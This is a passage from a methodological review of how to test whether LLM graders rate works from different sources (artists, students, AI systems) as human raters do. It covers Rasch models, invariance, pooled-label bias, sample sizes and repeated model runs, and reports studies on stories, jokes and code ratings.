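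Jiao, Song and Lee (2025), in *Comparing Human and AI Rater Effects Using the Many-Facet Rasch Model*, applied the Rasch model to scores for 120 texts by 30 American students of Chinese. Two human examiners and ten LLMs scored every text. For the overall scores, severity ranged from −0.81 for the first examiner to 1.25 for Gemini 2.0. The second examiner was at −0.20, and eight of the LLMs were closer to the second examiner than the first examiner was. This may overstate how closely the LLMs match human raters, because the second examiner had also provided the scored examples given to the LLMs.

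The basic Rasch model has no term for a rater who compresses differences, so researchers look for compression in fit statistics. These compare how far a rater's scores vary from the Rasch model's predictions with how much variation the model predicts. The expected value is 1, and Jiao and colleagues treat values below 0.7 as a possible sign that a rater avoids extreme scores. Both examiners had values of about 0.6. However, an unusually consistent rater also gets a low value, so the examiners may have been less erratic than the ten models.

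### Adding a rater-by-source term

To test whether a rater treats sources differently, the researcher subtracts one more term, β(rater, source), from the right-hand side. This term measures how much stricter the rater is with a source than its general severity would predict. Testers call this differential rater functioning.

The terms need a reference point, which researchers can provide by fixing θ and δ at the values estimated from human ratings. Suppose a grader then has β = 0.4 for artists and −0.4 for an AI system. The difference is 0.8 logits, so when people consider two works equally good, the grader's odds of giving the higher of two neighbouring scores are e^0.8 ≈ 2.2 times as high for the AI system's work as for the artist's.

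Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, fitted terms of this kind to nine LLMs, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The models rated 5,990 social media comments on ten questions that measure hate speech, and the researchers placed the models' answers on a scale built from the ratings of 11,143 people. The categories were the 14 groups that the comments targeted, such as Muslims or gay people, rather than the sources of the comments, but the statistics are the same.

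Of the 126 terms (9 models × 14 groups), 82 were significant at the 5% level, where chance would produce about six. A joint test of all the terms gave χ² = 2,723. All nine models rated comments about Muslims as more hateful than their general severity predicted, and they generally rated comments about gay people as less hateful than predicted. The count of 82 is probably too high. The statistical model treats a grader's ten answers about one comment as independent and has no term for how that grader reacts to the particular comment, so its standard errors are likely too small. This is unlikely to explain the whole result.

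Question order can change how strictly a model grades. When Sachdeva and Boudol reversed the order of the ten questions in the same study, four of the nine models became significantly stricter. For GPT-OSS 120B, the odds of choosing the higher of two neighbouring answers fell by a factor of 1.84, which would lower a 50% chance to 35%. If people and the grader get the questions in different orders, researchers could mistake this effect for a difference in judgement.

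A grader's severity can also depend on the criterion. *Judging the Judges*, a 2026 conference paper on school essays, found that an LLM matched a human expert's overall severity but was more lenient about the development of ideas and stricter about language conventions.

### When scores do not measure the same thing

All of these comparisons assume some degree of measurement invariance, which means that a score measures the same thing for both rater types. For a single rating scale, a common model is

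score = ν + λ × quality + error

Here ν is the baseline score and λ is the number of points the score rises per unit of quality. If people and the grader respond to the same quality with the same λ, the gaps they show between sources are comparable. If ν is also the same, their score levels are comparable too.

When invariance fails, some comparisons remain possible:

| What people and the grader share | What a researcher can still compare |
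|---|---|
| Quality, units and baseline | Level, source gaps and order |
| Quality and units | Source gaps and order |
| Quality only, with scores in proportion | Order, and relative distances, such as whether amateurs lie halfway between artists and the AI system |
| Quality only, with unequal stretching | Order |
| Not even the quality | How well one set of scores predicts the other |

Grader B's small gap is therefore ambiguous. If B and people share a scale, no stretching of that scale can remove the interaction. But if B's units differ from theirs, it might separate the sources just as well and show the difference in fewer points. A reversed order is more robust, because it remains even if each rater type stretches the scale differently, apart from the distortion of averages described above. The failed invariance test on the drawings makes the sizes of those gaps similarly uncertain,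 but it doesn't explain why unguided GPT-4o's ratings didn't follow the human order.

Sachdeva and Boudol also built a scale from the LLMs' answers alone. They shifted the human scale so that one question had the same difficulty on both, then compared how far the other questions lay from it. The milder questions, such as those about respect and insults, were spaced similarly on the two scales, but those about dehumanisation, violence and genocide lay much further apart on the LLM scale. The comments still ranked in nearly the same order on both scales (Spearman correlation 0.916).

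LLMs can agree closely even when a rating scale works poorly. On the question about violence, the nine models had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.758, but the thresholds between the five answers were out of order. In a Rasch model, this means that at least one middle answer is never the most likely choice, however hateful the comment is. Merging such answers with their neighbours leaves fewer levels but separates them more reliably.

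In other data, humans and LLMs differ even in how they order the items. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, fitted one Rasch model to eight people's ratings of 1,600 news summaries and another to those of 17 fairly small LLMs. The two sets of quality estimates correlated at only 0.37, and with reported reliabilities of 0.86 and 0.95, correcting for noise would raise this only to about 0.41. The two panels were still not measuring the same thing after adjustment for severity and thresholds. When the researchers kept only the three human experts and the seven largest models, the rank correlation was 0.69.

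### What standardising and ranking do to the question

When rater types use the scale differently, researchers often standardise the scores within each type by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. This removes differences in average score and overall spread, so a grader that shrinks all the distances between scores by the same proportion looks the same as people, as with the standardised effects described earlier. The test then compares the size of the gap between sources relative to each rater type's own variation. This is a reasonable comparison, but it doesn't show whether the grader would report the right gap in points.

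Standardising can also create an interaction. Suppose people and a grader both rate artists 2 points above an AI system, and each source supplies half the works. The standard deviation within each source is 1 for people's scores and 2 for the grader's. Across all works, the standard deviations are √(1 + 1) = 1.41 and √(4 + 1) = 2.24, so the standardised gaps are 1.41 and 0.89. The grader seems to compress the gap only because its scores vary more within each source. This can easily happen when a study compares the average of many people's scores with a single run of a model.

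Standardising each rater's scores is even riskier if raters see different mixtures of works. In the extreme case, where each rater scores only one source, standardising sets every source's mean to zero and removes the gap the study was supposed to measure.

Ranks have similar problems. If people and a grader both score every artist's work above every AI work, ranking the works separately for each rater type gives both the same gap in ranks, even if the original gaps were 2 points for one and 0.4 points for the other. Ranking all the scores together can instead create an interaction. Suppose people give three works, by an AI system, an amateur and an artist, scores of 2, 3 and 6, and a grader scores each work one point higher, at 3, 4 and 7. The joint ranks, with ties shared, are 1, 2.5 and 5 for people and 2.5, 4 and 6 for the grader. The gap between the artist and the AI system was 4 points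 for both, but it is 4 ranks for people and 3.5 for the grader.

Rohrer and Arslan note in *Precise Answers to Vague Questions* that interactions can appear or disappear depending on scaling decisions. A study that will report differences in rating points needs to run its main test in points, with an ordinal model as a check. If the two analyses disagree, the researcher can still report the interaction in points but has little basis for saying that the grader judges the sources differently.

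### Does a longer scale help?

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had 12 graduate students and six LLMs rate the same 150 items on three scales. The absolute-agreement ICC between the average human and average LLM scores was 0.853 on a scale from 0 to 5, 0.805 from 0 to 10 and 0.840 from 0 to 100. With 150 items, the 95% interval for 0.853 is roughly 0.80 to 0.89, so the ranking of the scales is uncertain. The ranking also varied by task, with agreement highest from 0 to 100 for judging whether sentences have similar meanings and from 0 to 10 for chatbot answers.

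This experiment tested only the effect of the numbers at the ends of the scale. Raters could use fractions on every scale, so it doesn't show whether finer steps help. It does show that a model's scores on one scale may not be a simple multiple of its scores on another. After the researchers converted all scores to a range from 0 to 1, the ICC across the three scales was 0.972 for Mistral 7B's ratings of toxicity but only 0.479 for its ratings of chatbot answers. Collecting human scores from 1 to 7 and model scores from 0 to 100, then rescaling them to match, could therefore create a difference between human and model raters.

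A longer scale doesn't guarantee finer distinctions. GPT-5 produced many ties on Landesberg's scale from 0 to 100, and a lenient grader may put most works between 90 and 100. A more direct way to leave room for differences is to describe the top score as something few works in the study will reach.

### Scores before rounding

An LLM assigns a probability to each possible score before it outputs one. Averaging the scores, weighted by these probabilities, gives an unrounded score. If a model gives one work a 55% chance of a 4 and a 45% chance of a 5, the unrounded score is 4.45. Another work with chances of 90% and 10% gets 4.10. Rounding turns both into a 4 and hides the difference of 0.35. Rounding errors tend to cancel out when a source's works are spread over several scores, but not when nearly all of them lie between the same two. If the provider doesn't disclose the probabilities, averaging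 many runs approximates the unrounded score, as long as the model's settings allow its answers to vary.

A model's internal activity may contain still more information. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) studied Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5 as they rated news summaries on four criteria. The judges' reported scores were rounded to whole numbers. The researchers trained probes, simple statistical models that predict experts' ratings from a few dozen features of a judge's internal activity. On 320 summaries not used in training, the probes agreed with the experts better than the reported scores did in seven of eight cases. For Gemma 3's coherence ratings, agreement with the experts rose from an alpha of 0.50 with the reported scores to 0.68 with the probe.

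The largest improvement was for fluency, where Gemma 3's alpha rose from −0.42 to 0.56. A difference in the overall level of scores can make alpha negative, even if the model doesn't rank fluent summaries last. If experts gave every summary a 5 and the model gave every summary a 3, alpha would be about −1. The researchers suggest that their rubric may have caused such a difference, because it penalised formatting problems and all the summaries were in lower case. A probe trained on expert ratings learns the experts' level, which accounts for some of its advantage. When Haldar and colleagues used the same kind of training to adjust the reported scores, those scores improved but still did worse than the probes.

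Sixteen systems wrote the summaries, and summaries by every system could appear in both the training and the test data. The system that wrote a summary explained up to 31% of the variation in expert ratings. This complicates comparisons between sources, because a probe could gain accuracy by identifying the system and predicting its usual rating. The researchers doubt that this explains their results, because probes using features specific to each criterion did best. A stricter test would leave one system out of the training data and check whether the probe's ratings of that system still match the experts' ratings.

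## Which people, how many works and how many model runs does a fair test need?

Experts and lay readers can rate the same sources very differently, so whether an LLM grader passes a test may depend on who the human raters are. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) gave 28 writers, almost all from creative writing programmes, and three LLMs the same instructions for imitating one of 50 acclaimed authors. The 28 writers, serving as expert judges, and 131 lay judges then picked the better-written excerpt from pairs of one human and one AI text, without knowing which was which. A majority of three experts or five lay judges decided each pair.

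| Share of pairs in which the human text won | Experts | Lay judges |
|---|---|---|
| Against LLMs with a detailed prompt (150 pairs) | 82.7% | 44.0% |
| Against a fine-tuned LLM (90 pairs) | 37.8% | 31.1% |

In the first comparison, the experts clearly preferred the human texts. The lay judges' 44.0% is 66 of 150 pairs, which is compatible with no preference (p ≈ .14). For the second comparison, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on the books of 30 living authors, and the experts' preference reversed. Fine-tuning probably explains most of the 45-point shift, but perhaps not all of it, because this comparison also covered fewer authors and only one model.

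A grader that preferred the human text 80% of the time in both comparisons would have matched the experts in the first and contradicted them in the second. Validating a grader on one AI system's work therefore doesn't validate it for another system's. Merging the two panels wouldn't help, because with equal weights the human texts would have won about 63% of the pairs in the first comparison, which matches neither group's preference.

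The experts also agreed with one another more than the lay judges did, with kappas for writing quality of 0.41 to 0.67, compared with 0.07 to 0.22. Conflicting preferences partly cancel out in a vote, so a win rate near 50% doesn't show that individual readers have no preference.

Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, looked for such differences in taste in five existing datasets, with 1,471 stories and 101 readers. For each reader, they trained a statistical model to predict which of two stories the reader would prefer from 17 features of the text, such as sentence length and range of topics. They then divided the readers into two groups by which features mattered most in their models. One group were mostly lay readers and the other mostly experts, although the method used no information about the readers' backgrounds.

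Across the datasets, the preference for AI stories ranged from 57.59% among business students to 2.16% among critics and professional writers. These figures don't isolate the effect of expertise, because the human authors differed too. The students compared stories by a small language model with stories by average writers, while the critics compared LLM stories with stories from *The New Yorker*. Chakrabarty and Dhillon provide stronger evidence about expertise, since both their panels judged the same pairs.

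The result also depends on the question raters are asked. In *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), 18 trained annotators compared 100 pairs of narratives and chose the human-written one as more creative in 88. They were instructed to consider how predictable the plot was and how original its events were. Readers asked which plot they enjoyed more might have chosen differently. Researchers therefore need to choose the question as well as the panel before they collect ratings.

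### Comparing the grader with a held-out person

Even suitable raters disagree with one another, so it would be unfair to expect perfect agreement from an LLM grader. A better standard is how well one rater agrees with the rest. The researcher leaves out one rater, compares that rater's scores and the LLM's scores separately with those of the remaining raters, and repeats this for everyone on the panel.

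*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) turns this idea into a formal test that needs at least three people and 50 to 100 items. The test leaves out each person in turn and checks, for each item, whether the grader or that person is closer to the others' ratings. The grader beats that person if it is at least as close on a large enough share of items, with a small allowance in its favour because human ratings cost more. It passes if it beats at least half of the people.

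The test doesn't account for who made each work, so a grader that favours one source can pass. Suppose individual people's scores vary around a large panel's average with a standard deviation of 1 point. A grader matches that average exactly for artists' works but scores every AI work 0.3 points above it. The grader will be closer to the panel's average than a typical person on almost all of the artists' works and about 76% of the AI works. It will pass easily, even though the gap between its scores for the two sources is wrong by 0.3 points.

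Researchers can apply the same idea to source gaps. Suppose five people rate the same works, and their gaps between artists and an AI system are 2.4, 2.1, 2.0, 1.8 and 1.7 points. The first person's gap is 0.5 points above the average of the other four, and the last person's is about 0.4 below. A grader with a gap of 1.6 is 0.4 below the average of all five, so it differs from the panel about as much as some members do. It might be an acceptable replacement for one member but a poor one for the whole panel, because members' deviations tend to cancel out in the panel's average, while the grader's deviation remains however many works it scores.

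### How pooled ratings can flatter a grader

Many studies combine the human ratings of each item into a median or mean. They then compare the grader's agreement with this pooled label to individual people's agreement with one another. This favours the grader, because pooling removes much of the noise from the scores it has to match. Suppose each person's score is the work's quality plus personal noise of equal variance. Two people's scores then correlate at 0.50, but one person's scores correlate at 0.65 with the average of six others. A grader exactly as noisy as a person would also reach 0.65 and seem better than people.

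He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, measured this effect in three sets of software engineering ratings: 1,163 code summaries with three human ratings each, 400 commit messages (programmers' notes explaining a change to code) with six each, and 124 pieces of code with nine readability ratings each. For each set, they took the LLM grader that had done best in the original study. They calculated Krippendorff's alpha between that grader and the median human rating, and between each held-out rater and the median of the others.

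| Works and criterion | Grader and pooled label | People with one another | Held-out person and pooled label |
|---|---|---|---|
| All commit messages, reason for the change | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Disputed commit messages, same criterion | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| All pieces of code, readability | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.40 |
| Disputed summaries of Java code, content | 0.45 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

In rating how well all the commit messages explained the reason for a change, GPT-4 seemed to do better than people, but a held-out person did slightly better than GPT-4. Mistral Large's apparent lead of 0.05 on readability became a deficit of 0.12, though this was not significant. Across all works, the graders scored below the held-out person in all nine comparisons, one for each combination of criterion and programming language.

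The graders' apparent advantage was largest on works that people disagreed about. For disputed commit messages, GPT-4's lead fell from 0.24 to a non-significant 0.06 when it was compared with a held-out person. For disputed code summaries, GPT-4-turbo kept its lead in the same comparison, because the held-out person's agreement with the others was also close to zero.

That lead can come from the way researchers select disputed works. Suppose they pick a work because two people rated it 2 and 5, a gap that may be partly due to chance. Any other rater who gives it a 3 or 4 will agree with each of them better than they agree with each other. To check this, He and colleagues put a person in the grader's place and selected the disputed summaries using only the other two people's ratings. This person also appeared to outperform the human raters, with a lead of 0.48 for Java and 0.39 for Python.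 GPT-4-turbo's leads in the same check were smaller, at 0.26 and 0.30.

A researcher can avoid the problem by having one group of people select the disputed works and another provide the ratings for the comparison. When He and colleagues split the six raters of commit messages this way, GPT-4's lead on the reason for the change shrank to 0.03.

They also tested three newer models, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5. All three scored significantly below the held-out person in all nine comparisons. Opus 4.8 agreed with the pooled labels better than the older graders did in four of the nine, and the other two models did so in only two. These results do not show that newer models are worse at recognising good work, because the prompts came from the original studies, which had selected them for older models, and because alpha also falls when a grader is merely stricter or more lenient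 than people.

The choice of measure can change which grader looks better. He and colleagues propose Human-Ceiling Agreement, which is 0 for a grader that scores at random and 1 for a grader that agrees with individual people as closely as they agree with one another. The measure gives more weight to works on which people agree. For readability, the three newer models scored 0.85 to 0.88 on it and Mistral Large scored 0.82, although Mistral Large was ahead of them on alpha. The confidence intervals overlap widely, so neither ranking is certain.

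None of this tests source gaps, although the data would have allowed it. In the original study of commit messages, the same six people also rated 400 messages written by LLMs, but He and colleagues used only the human-written ones.

### Works and people are both samples

Researchers usually use a study of 50 drawings by artists to draw conclusions about artists' drawings in general. If the 50 happen to include several that people love, asking another thousand people about the same drawings will give the same inflated result with a misleadingly small standard error. Similarly, if the five people on a panel happen to be fond of artists' work, showing them more drawings will not make their ratings typical of other people's.

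The analysis has to treat both works and people as random effects, meaning samples from larger populations. The two effects are crossed when each person rates many works and each work has several raters. *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2012) shows that ignoring either effect can seriously bias an analysis.

The mixed-effects model described earlier includes both. It allows people to differ in strictness, but not in how much they prefer one source. If their preferences do differ, the model needs another random term for each combination of person and source. Without this term, it treats a hundred ratings from one person who strongly prefers artists' work as a hundred separate signs that people in general prefer it.

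### How many works per source?

The required number of works depends on how much the difference between people's and the grader's scores varies from one work to the next. If σ is the standard deviation of these differences within a source and Δ is the smallest interaction worth detecting, the number of works per source is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / Δ²

The 1.96 is for a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 is for 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting an interaction of size Δ. If σ is 1 point and Δ is 0.3, n is 2 × 7.84 / 0.09, or about 174 works per source. Halving the interaction quadruples the number:

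| Interaction to detect | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 points | 174 | 698 | 1,570 |
| 0.3 points | 44 | 174 | 392 |
| 0.6 points | 11 | 44 | 98 |

By this formula, the drawing study had 80% power to detect an interaction of about 0.25σ between artists' drawings and self-guided AI drawings. With 100 stories from each source, the story study had the same power only for interactions of about 0.4σ or larger. Researchers need slightly more works to show that two gaps match within a given margin than to detect a difference the size of that margin. If σ is 1 point and the gaps are truly equal, an equivalence test with a margin of 0.3 points needs about 190 works per source for 80% power.

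These numbers apply only to the particular people on the panel. If the researcher wants to generalise to other people, and each person rates works from both sources, the variance of the estimated interaction is roughly

2σ²/n + τ²/m

where m is the number of people and τ is the standard deviation of their individual source gaps. Adding works shrinks only the first term. With σ = 1, n = 174 and τ = 0.5, a panel of 10 people reduces the power to detect an interaction of 0.3 from 80% to about 35%. With 50 people, it is about 65%.

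For a fixed number of human ratings, rating more works fewer times each usually gives a more precise estimate of the gap between sources, if enough people take part. But measuring agreement on individual works requires several ratings per work. He and colleagues say a held-out comparison needs at least four raters to remove much of the noise from the pooled label. A practical compromise is to collect extra ratings for only some works.

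### Why thirty runs are not thirty people

Thirty runs of one model with the same prompt repeat the same tendencies with some random variation, so they don't provide the range of tastes that thirty people would. Suppose a grader scores 20 works from one source 30 times each. Its average scores for the works have a standard deviation of 0.6 points, and its repeated scores for the same work have a standard deviation of 0.3. Treating all 600 scores as independent gives a standard error of 0.03 for the source mean. The correct value is 0.13, because the scores come from only 20 works.

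More runs reduce only the noise between runs, which is often a small part of the total variance. In the sample-size example, suppose σ² = 1 consists of 0.70 from lasting disagreement about particular works, 0.25 from noise in the average of six people, and 0.05 from noise in a single run. Using 30 runs would reduce the number of works needed per source from 174 to 166, while using twelve people instead of six would reduce it to 153.

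Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, explains how to plan such a study with generalizability theory, which splits the variation in scores by its causes. If every model rates every work with every prompt, the error variance that affects how works compare with one another is

σ²(work × prompt)/q + σ²(work × model)/m + σ²(work × prompt × model)/(qm) + σ²(run)/(qmr)

where q is the number of prompts, m the number of models and r the number of runs per combination. The number of runs appears only in the last term. The generalizability coefficient is the share of variance that comes from real differences between works. In Kishore's simulated example, one run of one model with one prompt had a coefficient of .74, and five runs raised it to .78. Even infinitely many runs would have raised it only to .80. One run from each of three models gave .87.

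The simulated values don't describe any particular LLM, but real graders show a similar pattern. In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, scores from ten runs of one grader on the same sample had an average standard deviation of 0.043 to 0.054, depending on the criterion. Across three different graders, the average was 0.100 to 0.221.

Some graders are unstable enough that a single run is risky. Lu and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet judge 20 solutions to practical problems three times each, and it gave the same verdict all three times in only 40% of cases. With two possible verdicts, three coin flips would all match 25% of the time. Over half of the consistent verdicts were wrong, and repeating the runs would not have corrected those errors.

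A grader can also give stable scores and still misjudge the gap between sources. Kiuchi, Fujimoto and colleagues (2025), in *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment*, had 15 counselling experts and four LLM graders score 18 simulated counselling sessions. Three versions of an AI counsellor each produced six of the sessions, and each LLM grader scored every session three times. When scoring how well the counsellor worked in partnership with the client, all four LLM graders were consistent across runs, with ICCs of at least .90. But the experts' scores showed a gap of 1.11 points between GPT-4-turbo with structured instructions and GPT-4-turbo with minimal instructions, while Gemini 3.5 Flash's scores showed a gap of 2.92.

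For overall quality, the experts rated GPT-4-turbo 0.83 points higher with structured instructions than with minimal ones, while two graders, GPT-5.5 and Fable 5, both rated it 0.47 points lower. The interaction between rater type and counsellor version was significant (p < .001), but the statistical model had no term for a grader's reaction to a particular session, so it probably gave the repeated runs too much weight. An interaction of 1.30 points is still convincing with six sessions per version, because it would be 4.5 standard errors from zero even if σ were 0.5.

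### Keeping the sources comparable

If artists draw landscapes and an AI system draws portraits, a source gap could come from the subject rather than the source. Giving all makers the same prompts, as Chakrabarty and Dhillon did, prevents this and lets the researcher compare works from the same prompt in pairs. If the difference between people's scores and the grader's has a correlation of 0.3 across the two works in a pair, the sample-size example needs about 122 pairs instead of 174 works per source.

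Chakrabarty and Dhillon also held the writers strictly to the length of the original author's excerpt. Length matters here because a grader may reward it more than people do. Kishore built such a bonus into simulated data, and the usual checks of reliability and agreement with people missed it. The bonus was 0.23 points per standard deviation of length, so if one source's texts were one standard deviation longer on average, the gap the grader showed between sources would be off by 0.23 points.

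New or unpublished works are safer to use because raters may recognize well-known ones even when the makers' names are hidden. Chakrabarty and Dhillon left the famous authors' own excerpts out of the quality comparison because judges might have read them or found them online. An LLM grader's training data may likewise include well-known works and praise for them. Nobody in the study judged their own writing, and a similar rule for LLM graders would exclude works by the same model.

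Human raters and LLM graders also need to see the works in the same way. Kiuchi and colleagues showed each expert three sessions together, one from each version of the counsellor, labelled Moon, Star and Sun. Each label always stood for the same version, so an expert who disliked one Moon session might have expected little of the next. The LLM graders scored one session at a time. Some of the disagreement between experts and graders may therefore come from this difference in presentation.

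Scoring each work in a separate request keeps one rating from affecting the next. *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges* (2026) warns that when a grader scores several works in one request, its rating of the fifth can depend on its output for the fourth. If works from one source tend to come first, this can look like a source effect.

Each source also needs several makers if the conclusion is to apply to a category such as artists or AI systems. Wells and Windschitl (1999) argue that a study needs several examples of a category whenever those examples might differ from one another. In one of Marco and colleagues' datasets, all 60 human texts were by the novelist Patricio Pron, so the comparison with GPT-4 is about Pron rather than writers in general. Another dataset contained only five human stories.

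Many works by a few makers provide less information than the same number by different makers. If a source has k works from each maker, and the differences between people's and the grader's scores have a correlation of ρ among works by the same maker, the test needs 1 + (k − 1)ρ times as many works as it would if each had a different maker. With six works per maker and ρ = 0.2, this factor is 2, so 174 works provide only as much information as 87 works by different makers.

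Likewise, a test of one model with one prompt provides evidence about that combination, not about LLM graders in general. When Lu and colleagues asked whether a solution was unconventional instead of whether it was conventional, about 20% of the verdicts contradicted the earlier ones. Kishore recommends testing several prompts with the same meaning and stating whether the conclusions apply only to the chosen models or also to other LLMs. Even a new version of the same model may need a new test. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay scoring, severity changed significantly in all five comparisons between model versions.

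## What have other studies found about stories, jokes, exams and research writing?

Without examples, GPT-4o did not rank the sources of the drawings as people did. At one extreme among studies of written work, people ranked the human work first out of ten and the LLM grader ranked it eighth. At the other, the difference between the LLM and human raters was too small to detect. Few of these studies tested whether the gaps between sources differed between LLM and human raters, but most published averages that can be used to estimate this roughly.

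### Stories by students and chatbots

For an experiment on short stories, op ‘t Hof, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of (Dis)similarities Between the Creator and the Assessor*, collected work from Chinese students, Dutch students, the Chinese chatbot Kimi and ChatGPT (version 3.5). They drew four stories from each group at random, two that followed an instruction to be creative and two that followed an instruction not to be. New students, 30 Chinese and 30 Dutch, rated all 16 stories from 1 to 6 without knowing who had written them. Each chatbot did the same in 30 separate conversations. Averaging the published figures over the two groups of students and over the two chatbots gives these means:

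| Quality and assessors | Human stories | AI stories | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originality, students | 3.53 | 3.20 | +0.33 |
| Originality, chatbots | 4.09 | 4.07 | +0.02 |
| Appropriateness, students | 3.83 | 3.87 | −0.04 |
| Appropriateness, chatbots | 4.76 | 5.03 | −0.27 |

Students rated the human stories as more original than the AI stories, while the chatbots rated the two about equally. For appropriateness, meaning how reasonable and valuable a story is in its context, the chatbots rated the AI stories higher and the students rated the two about equally. The interaction between rater type and story source was 0.31 points for originality and 0.23 for appropriateness. The chatbots also gave higher scores overall, by 0.71 points for originality and 1.04 for appropriateness.

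The researchers did test the interaction, but under another name. Their statistical model has no variable for the creator. It has one for whether assessor and creator match (both human or both AI), and another for "match by assessor". Suppose a is +½ for a human assessor and −½ for an AI one, and c is the same for the creator. Then

match = 2ac

which is +½ when assessor and creator are of the same kind and −½ when they are not. Since this variable is the product of assessor and creator, the published "match" effect is the rater-by-source interaction. The other variable is

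match × a = 2a²c = c/2

because a² is always ¼. The assessor has dropped out of the formula, so "match by assessor" is the main effect of the creator, or how far all the assessors together prefer human stories.

The match coefficients were 0.13 standard deviations for originality (p < .001) and 0.09 for appropriateness (p < .05). The gaps of human and AI assessors differ by twice the match coefficient, so the interactions are 0.26 and 0.18 standard deviations. The match-by-assessor coefficients were 0.31 for originality and −0.23 for appropriateness. Despite their name, they don't measure the disagreement between human and AI assessors, and reading them that way gives the wrong size for both ratings and the wrong sign for appropriateness.

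We can infer little about other stories from these p-values, because the model treats the assessors as a sample but not the stories. A cruder check counts each of the four groups of creators as one data point. For originality, students scored the two groups of human stories 0.64 and 0.48 points lower than the chatbots did, and the two groups of AI stories 0.78 and 0.96 points lower. The interaction is still 0.31 points, but with only four groups its p-value is about .12. The 60 conversations also come from only two chatbots.

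The averages hide differences between assessors of the same type. The gap in originality (human minus AI stories) was +0.46 for the Chinese students, +0.20 for the Dutch students, +0.14 for ChatGPT and −0.10 for Kimi. ChatGPT was closer to the Dutch students than the Chinese students were. It also ranked the four groups of stories in the same order as the Dutch students did, with the Chinese students' stories first and the Dutch students' own last. For appropriateness, most of the chatbots' preference for AI stories came from Kimi, whose gap was −0.41, compared with −0.13 for ChatGPT. Kimi received all 16 stories in one message, while ChatGPT received them one at a time, which may account for some of the difference.

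Translation is another complication. Every story existed in Chinese and English. ChatGPT drafted each translation and two of the researchers checked it, so the Chinese and Dutch students read each other's stories largely in ChatGPT's wording.

The article also reports that ChatGPT's scores for individual stories had almost no correlation with anyone else's, but this result is doubtful. ChatGPT's mean creativity scores for the four groups of stories range from 3.37 to 4.81. Differences that large imply an intraclass correlation of at least 0.3 between its conversations, but the reported value is 0.13. The group means from ChatGPT and from the Dutch students also correlate almost perfectly (r = 0.99), yet the reported correlation over the 16 stories is −0.02. This may be because the agreement calculations had ChatGPT's stories in the wrong order, in which case the group means would still be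 right.

### Jokes: small gaps between good and bad

Oogiri is a Japanese comedy game in which players answer a topic with a punchline. Sakabe, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Capabilities of LLMs in Humor*, chose 200 topics from two Oogiri websites. For each topic they took the human jokes with the most, an average number of, and the fewest votes, and had three LLMs write one joke each. They added a serious answer by GPT-4.1 and a winning joke that belonged to a different topic. Four native speakers of Japanese rated each response from 0 to 4, and the same three LLMs graded all of them with the same instructions. These are the means for overall funniness:

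| Response | People | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human joke, most votes | 2.56 | 2.64 | 3.36 | 2.78 |
| Human joke, average votes | 1.91 | 2.60 | 3.30 | 2.61 |
| Human joke, fewest votes | 1.23 | 2.46 | 3.24 | 2.53 |
| Joke by Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.80 | 2.95 | 3.35 | 2.89 |
| Joke by GPT-4.1 | 1.62 | 2.90 | 3.20 | 2.85 |
| Joke by Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.50 | 2.79 | 3.16 | 2.83 |
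| Joke for a different topic | 0.68 | 2.41 | 3.29 | 2.18 |
| Serious answer | 0.98 | 1.40 | 1.33 | 1.33 |

Human raters scored adjacent tiers of human-written jokes more than 0.6 points apart, with 1.33 points between the top and bottom tiers. All three LLM graders ranked the tiers in the same order, but their gaps between top and bottom were only 0.18, 0.13 and 0.25 points.

People also rated the most popular human jokes 0.92 points above the average AI joke, while GPT-4.1 and Claude rated them 0.24 and 0.08 points below it. Gemini rated them only 0.13 points above it, but for a different reason. It scored every source except the serious answers between 3.16 and 3.36, so nearly any two of those sources would come out about level. It also rated the least popular human jokes level with the average AI joke.

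The top tier of human jokes is a hard standard, because each of those jokes had beaten at least nine others, while the LLMs had one attempt per topic. Averaging the three human tiers gives a fairer comparison. On that average, people rated the human jokes 0.26 points higher than the AI jokes, and Gemini rated them 0.06 points higher. GPT-4.1 and Claude rated the AI jokes higher, by 0.31 and 0.22 points respectively.

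Sakabe and colleagues did not test whether the gap between the best human jokes and the AI jokes differs between LLM and human raters, but there is little doubt that it does. The difference is 1.16 points for GPT-4.1, 0.79 for Gemini and 1.00 for Claude, and the published standard deviations imply a standard error of about 0.1 even under cautious assumptions.

The graders did better at comparing the AI systems with one another. People found Gemini's jokes funniest, then GPT-4.1's, then Claude's, and all three graders ranked them in that order, so GPT-4.1 and Claude both rated Gemini's jokes above their own. The graders also rated the serious answers as unfunny. They did very badly on jokes written for a different topic. People rated these lowest of all, but Gemini rated them almost as high as the winners.

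LLM graders and people agreed only weakly on how funny individual jokes were. The rank correlations between their ratings were 0.17 to 0.27 across all the responses, and GPT-4.1's was 0.03 among the most popular human jokes alone. GPT-4.1's clarity ratings were near the top of the scale, averaging 3.99 out of 4 for the AI jokes and 3.88 for the best human jokes. People found the human jokes clearer, giving them an average of 3.03 and the AI jokes 2.54.

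### Literature reviews: one source in the wrong place

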